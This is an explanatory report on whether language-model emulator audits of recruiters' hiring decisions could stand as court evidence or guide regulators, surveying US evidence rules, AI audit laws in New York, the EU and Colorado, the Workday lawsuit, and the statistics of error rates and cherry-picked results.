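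Judges also consider the factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), listed in RumbergerKirk's *No Sea Changes to See Here in 2023 Amendment to Rule 702*. They ask whether the method has been tested and peer-reviewed, how often it errs, what standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientists accept it.

An emulator audit can be tested, for example by planting biases for it to find or by running a correspondence experiment on the same employers. But a judge may reasonably want such a test to have been done already. Peer review would help only a little, because reviewers of a paper on triage have not examined an audit of the logistics firm.

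The biggest obstacle is the audit's unknown error rate. The court needs to know how often such an audit would report discrimination by recruiters who had not discriminated, and nobody has measured that. The Bordeaux researchers measured how often their emulator's predictions were wrong, but the audit's error rate could be much lower or much higher.

There are also no agreed standards for these audits. An expert has to choose the model, the rewriting instructions, the number of training runs and the size of skew that counts as bias. Two experts acting in good faith could get different answers from the same files, and an expert could also try several set-ups and present only the most helpful result. The calculation can also go wrong. Guerra-Adames and colleagues halved their headline figure without collecting any new data, and the firm's lawyers would certainly use that to challenge the audit.

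Statisticians have used regression in discrimination cases for decades, but the triage researchers call their own work a feasibility study. Such an early stage would be a particular problem in California's courts, which require new scientific techniques to be generally accepted.

### Proposed Rule 707

Federal rule-makers have also considered a separate rule for evidence produced by AI, Proposed Rule 707, which was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided not to recommend it for now and revised the draft for further study. The committee above it took no action in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule could not take effect for more than three years, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward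 mothballing" the project.

The delay makes little difference to emulator audits. Rule 707 would cover AI output that a party offers *without* an expert, and Rule 702 already applies when an expert relies on AI. The gap left by the delay would matter if, for example, a personnel manager with no technical training told the court what the emulator had predicted. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) covers an article in which Jeffrey Bellin proposes closing that gap by treating AI statements as hearsay, like a witness's account of what another person said.

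A judge can still use the revised draft as a list of questions about whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether the other side can examine it and reproduce the result. An emulator built from an open model and the firm's own files could do well on the first and third questions, but it would fail the one about validation.

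### Should a judge admit one?

One argument for admitting the audit is that courts already accept regressions, which also miss whatever the records omit. In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), the Supreme Court said that missing variables normally affect how much weight a regression deserves, not whether a court may hear it. An emulator can also use the cover letters and references that a regression leaves out. The firm has the files, so it can run its own version and show where the applicant's expert went wrong, much as Harvard answered one economist's model with another economist's. If the judge excludes the audit, the applicant may lose the only analysis that takes account of everything she wrote.

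The argument for excluding an emulator is that it has all the weaknesses of a regression and some of its own. Its predictions may be affected by associations from its general training, by how the file was rewritten, or by the random seed. An expert can show a court every coefficient in a regression and argue about which variables are missing, but can't do the same with the billions of parameters in a language model. Jurors may also give the altered file too much weight. They would see a rejected woman's file next to an identical one with a man's name and the word "interview" on it, and could easily mistake the prediction for a real decision.

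At present, courts have more reason to exclude the audit than to admit it, at least if the expert wants to say that the recruiters discriminated. The applicant has to show that the method is reliable, and she probably can't without a study comparing emulators with the people they imitate. A court might allow the narrower claim that a model trained on the firm's decisions gives women lower predictions, but a judge could fairly ask what that adds to a regression on the same files.

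The applicant's lawyers could still use the emulator before trial, if they can get the files. They could use it to find the women whose predictions change most when their sex is changed, then look for real men with similar applications whom the firm interviewed. They could show the recruiter both files and have the recruiter explain under oath what the difference was. The court would then hear about two real people, which is what the judges in the failed Racial Justice Act cases had asked for, and the emulator would never need to be in evidence.

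## Could regulators rely on such audits?

Regulators often have to choose which of thousands of employers or universities to investigate. An emulator audit might help them choose, even if no judge would accept it as proof. But none of the main laws on bias audits requires one, because they regulate automated tools rather than decisions that people make alone.

### Which decisions do the audit laws cover?

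New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, was the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). It covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion. Before using such a tool, an employer must commission an independent bias audit, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. The employer must repeat the audit every year.

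The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose the logistics firm buys a screening tool that passes 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 800 women. The rates are 30% and 25%, so the impact ratio for women is

0.25 / 0.30 ≈ 0.83

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, has traditionally treated a ratio below about 0.8 as a warning sign, so the tool narrowly passes. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. It doesn't require employers to act on a bad result, as the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains, although other laws still forbid discrimination.

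An impact ratio can't replace a test that swaps the applicant's sex. If the women in the example were better qualified and 36% would have passed under equal treatment, a tool that marked them down until only 30% passed would still have a perfect ratio of 1. The ratio can also make real discrimination look minor. In the field experiment, large American employers responded to 25% of applications with White names and 23% of equivalent applications with Black names, a ratio of 0.92.

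The law's scope is narrow even for software. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. An employer can therefore avoid the audit by treating a score as one factor among several. Gaebler and colleagues point out that employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

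In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. When the staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the right department. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

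The EU's AI Act covers more fields. Its list of high-risk systems includes AI meant for recruiting staff, deciding university admissions and helping judges apply the law. Unlike in New York, a company can't avoid the rules just by having a person make the final decision. But these rules don't apply until 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards were late.

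Colorado's 2024 act would have required companies to assess high-risk systems and guard against discrimination. The state replaced it with a narrower law in May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), requires companies to tell people when an automated tool materially influences a decision about them. After a bad outcome, companies must explain the tool's role and offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable. The law covers jobs and education, but its list of fields does not mention sentencing or parole.

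California and Illinois have mainly applied their existing discrimination laws to automated tools. California's employment regulations allow a court to consider whether an employer tested its system for bias and what it did about the results, but they don't require a bias audit. Illinois forbids employers from using AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect, and requires them to tell workers and applicants when they use it.

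| Law | Must someone test for bias? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes, every year | In force |
| EU AI Act, rules for employment, education and justice | Yes, the provider must check the system's data | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | No | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it |
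| California, employment regulations | No, but testing can help an employer's defence | In force since October 2025 |
| Illinois, amended Human Rights Act | No | In force since January 2026 |

If the logistics firm's recruiters read every application themselves, none of these laws requires anyone to check their decisions for bias. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but it mostly relies on someone complaining or an agency deciding to investigate. A firm that buys a fairly unbiased screening tool could therefore face more scrutiny than one whose recruiters have favoured men for years.

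### Would the emulator itself be regulated?

Local Law 144 would not cover an emulator used only to study past decisions, because it doesn't help anyone assess a candidate. Colorado's act also excludes people who develop and use a system solely for research, provided they don't use it in real decisions about people. The act could apply if the firm reopened a woman's application because the emulator predicted that a man would have got an interview. The prediction might then materially influence a decision about her, in which case the firm would have to follow the act's rules on notices.

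The EU's position is less clear. The AI Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, and an emulator built to study recruiters is not obviously a recruitment system. Even if it were, the Act has an exemption for systems that detect patterns in past decisions and don't replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The Act's example is software that looks for anomalies in a teacher's grading, which is quite close to an emulator audit.

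A system loses the exemption if it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their behaviour or performance at work. In one example from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a tool that looks for unusual hiring decisions would lose the exemption if it also evaluated the recruiters' personal characteristics. In another, a tool that analyses officials' past decisions keeps the exemption as long as nobody uses it to assess individual staff.

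By this reasoning, an emulator of the whole firm might be exempt, while one that estimates each recruiter's bias probably would not be. This is unfortunate, because only the second kind could show that one recruiter favours men and another favours women. A regulator might also decide that predicting an applicant's success from her file counts as profiling. High-risk status would add a good deal of paperwork and oversight, but it wouldn't ban the emulator. The Commission planned to finish the guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy (2026).

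### What are the agencies looking for?

On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC then moved to close its remaining disparate impact cases by the end of September. In December the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact in programmes that receive federal money, and in a June 2026 opinion it questioned whether the disparate impact rule in employment law is constitutional. The Education Department has concentrated on whether colleges still give weight to race, and demanded admissions data to find out.

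Supporters of the president's order against the disparate impact rule argue that an employer who can be sued over any racial gap has a reason to hire by quota, which means treating individuals differently because of race. Defenders of the rule reply that an employer can justify a practice by showing that the job requires it. Without the rule, they argue, employers could keep pointless requirements that shut out one group, as long as nobody could prove intent to discriminate. Congress wrote the rule into employment law in 1991, so workers can still sue even if the president stops agencies from enforcing it.

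The order matters less for emulator audits than for impact ratios, because changing the race in a file tests for disparate treatment, which federal agencies still pursue. An agency that suspected an employer of favouring minority applicants could use an emulator to test for this. But many language models favour minority applicants to begin with, and an agency that expected to find that preference might not check whether it came from the employer or the model. The same risk would exist if a model favoured men or White candidates and the agency suspected the employer of the same bias.

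European countries have equality bodies, public organisations that help victims of discrimination and promote equal treatment. Council of Europe guidelines discuss their powers under the AI Act and two EU directives. The AI Act can help them obtain documents about high-risk systems, but the directives are more useful for studying recruiters because they cover decisions made by people as well as by programs. EU countries had until June 2026 to give equality bodies the power to investigate suspected discrimination, obtain information and take part in court cases. National law still determines whether an equality body can demand thousands of applications without a specific complaint.

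### The Workday case

Private lawsuits may replace some of the enforcement that US federal agencies have given up. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips expects federal agencies to bring fewer cases about disparate impact from AI tools, and state agencies and individuals to bring more.

The leading example is Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, which sells hiring software to employers. Mobley alleges that its recommendation system discriminated against applicants by race, age and disability. Workday argued that it was not the applicants' employer, but the court let the claims proceed because Mobley had adequately alleged that Workday acted as the employers' agent, as Maynard Nexsen explains.

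In May 2025 the court gave preliminary permission for a nationwide collective action by applicants over 40. The applicants had applied to different employers, but the court saw a possible "unified policy" in the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen them, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim*. Workday then argued that federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate impact claims (HR Dive). The judge disagreed, and in July 2026 refused to let the company appeal immediately (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* tracks the case). These rulings concern whether the case can go forward, not whether the software discriminates.

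A unified policy is harder to find when people make the decisions. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court stopped about 1.5 million women from suing Walmart as a class, largely because local managers had decided pay and promotions at their own discretion. An emulator trained on all the managers' records could make their decisions look like a single policy, but the auditor would have created that unity by pooling the records. An emulator that included each manager's identity would be more useful, because the auditor could use it to test whether most managers leaned the same way.

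### Choosing whom to investigate

Suppose a regulator runs emulator audits on 1,000 employers, of which 50 discriminate. The audits catch 80% of the employers that discriminate and wrongly flag 10% of the others.

| | Discriminate | Do not discriminate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged employers (30%) discriminate. Most flags are wrong because there are 19 times as many fair employers as biased ones. The list is still useful, since a random choice of 135 employers would include only about seven that discriminate. The regulator could reasonably ask all 135 for more information, but publishing their names as discriminators would be very unfair.

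The regulator could improve the list by running a correspondence experiment on the 135 employers. If the experiment had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would flag about 32 of the biased employers and 10 of the fair ones, so about three quarters of the employers still flagged would be biased. With 1,000 applications per employer, the experiment would take 135,000 applications instead of a million, but it would be this accurate only for gaps of about six percentage points or more.

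A second emulator audit of the same files would help much less. If the first was wrong because recruiters knew something that isn't in the files, the second would probably be wrong for the same reason.

The error rates in the example are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. If the audit wrongly flagged 30% of fair employers, only 12% of the flagged employers would be biased. Small employers are also hard to audit because they make fewer decisions. Suppose each employer has 3,000 usable decisions, half of them about women, and the biased ones have a two-point gap against women. Even with emulators that reproduced the records perfectly, a regulator that flagged only statistically significant gaps against women would catch about 12 of the 50 biased employers and flag about 24 fair ones by chance.

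A regulator should try the method on a few dozen large employers first and run correspondence experiments on some that it flags and some that it doesn't. That would show how often the flags are right and how many biased employers the audit misses.

### Proving a violation

A regulator needs much stronger evidence to find that an employer broke the law than to open an inquiry. A 30% chance that a flag is right is not enough. Even if flags were right 77% of the time, roughly one in four accused employers would be innocent, and the emulator's prediction still wouldn't identify any real decision that went wrong. As in a private lawsuit, the audit is most useful for finding real files and witnesses, and the regulator should base its finding on those.

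### Checking whether a remedy works

Suppose the logistics firm settles a case and promises to treat women fairly. The regulator could run one emulator audit on decisions from before the settlement and another on decisions from after it. Comparing the two can be more reliable than a single audit, because errors that affect both equally cancel out. If side effects of the rewriting add two points to the gap in both periods, a fall from seven points to three is still a four-point improvement.

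The errors cancel only if they are the same in both periods, so the auditor would have to use the same base model, rewriting instructions and training method each time. Changes in the firm's records can also ruin the comparison. For example, an audit of the firm with the unrecorded practical test shows a false gap of five points. If the firm starts recording the test results, that gap will disappear even though the interviewers decide exactly as before.

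A before-and-after comparison also needs more data, because both measurements contain chance variation. With 4,000 usable decisions in one period, the smallest gap an auditor could reliably detect is about 3.8 points. With 4,000 in each period, the smallest detectable change is about

3.8 × √2 ≈ 5.4 points

A regulator should be particularly wary of ordering an employer to reduce the emulator's gap to zero. The firm with the unrecorded test could comply only by hiring women who had failed or rejecting men who had passed. It would then be treating applicants differently because of their sex to correct a bias that never existed.

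### Would employers agree to an audit?

An employer that audits its recruiters may create evidence for anyone who later sues, while one that doesn't can honestly say it knew of no problem. New York's experience suggests that employers will avoid audits where they can. Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* found results from only five companies about two months after the city began enforcing its law, and Gaebler and colleagues cite a count of nineteen after six months. Some of the other employers may have had no tool that the law covered. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers review their existing audits under legal privilege, to fix problems before they become liabilities.

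An employer that does run an emulator audit can also influence the result. Suppose the skew averages 1.1 points across training runs, with a standard deviation of half a point. If the auditor trains ten emulators with different random seeds, the lowest result will be about 0.3 points on average and the highest about 1.9. The employer could publish the lowest and a claimant the highest, and both would be real results from the same files. The employer could also report only the more likely decision for each file, which can hide a five-point gap.

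One proposed answer is to protect employers that test themselves. Under American credit law, a lender that tests its own staff for discrimination, for example by sending in people who pose as borrowers, can already keep the results confidential if it corrects any likely violations. But the protection covers only tests that produce information the lender could not get from its existing files. An emulator audit works entirely from existing files, so a similar rule for employers would probably have to mention such audits explicitly. Massachusetts instead gives employers a defence against pay discrimination claims if they have reviewed their pay in good faith and made reasonable progress.

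If audits are confidential, a woman who was turned down because of her sex may never find out. A fair compromise would keep the audit's results confidential but not the applications and decisions it examined, so her lawyers could still run their own analysis. The employer would lose this protection if it found a serious problem and did nothing.

Regulators could limit cherry-picking with a fixed protocol. Before anyone opened the files, the regulator would name the model, the rewriting instructions, the number of training runs and the size of gap that would lead to an inquiry. The protocol should also require placebo edits and the results of every run. New York City's rules leave much more to the auditor. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has set no standard for statistical significance and no requirements for the test data that auditors may use when they lack enough real data.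 A protocol would need regular updates as models change, and any flaw in it would affect every employer's audit.

Employers should also have a right of reply before a regulator publishes anything, because they often know relevant facts that aren't in the files. The firm with the practical test could clear itself of the false accusation by showing the regulator its test results. If it hadn't kept any results, the regulator could ask it to record them for a year and then repeat the audit.
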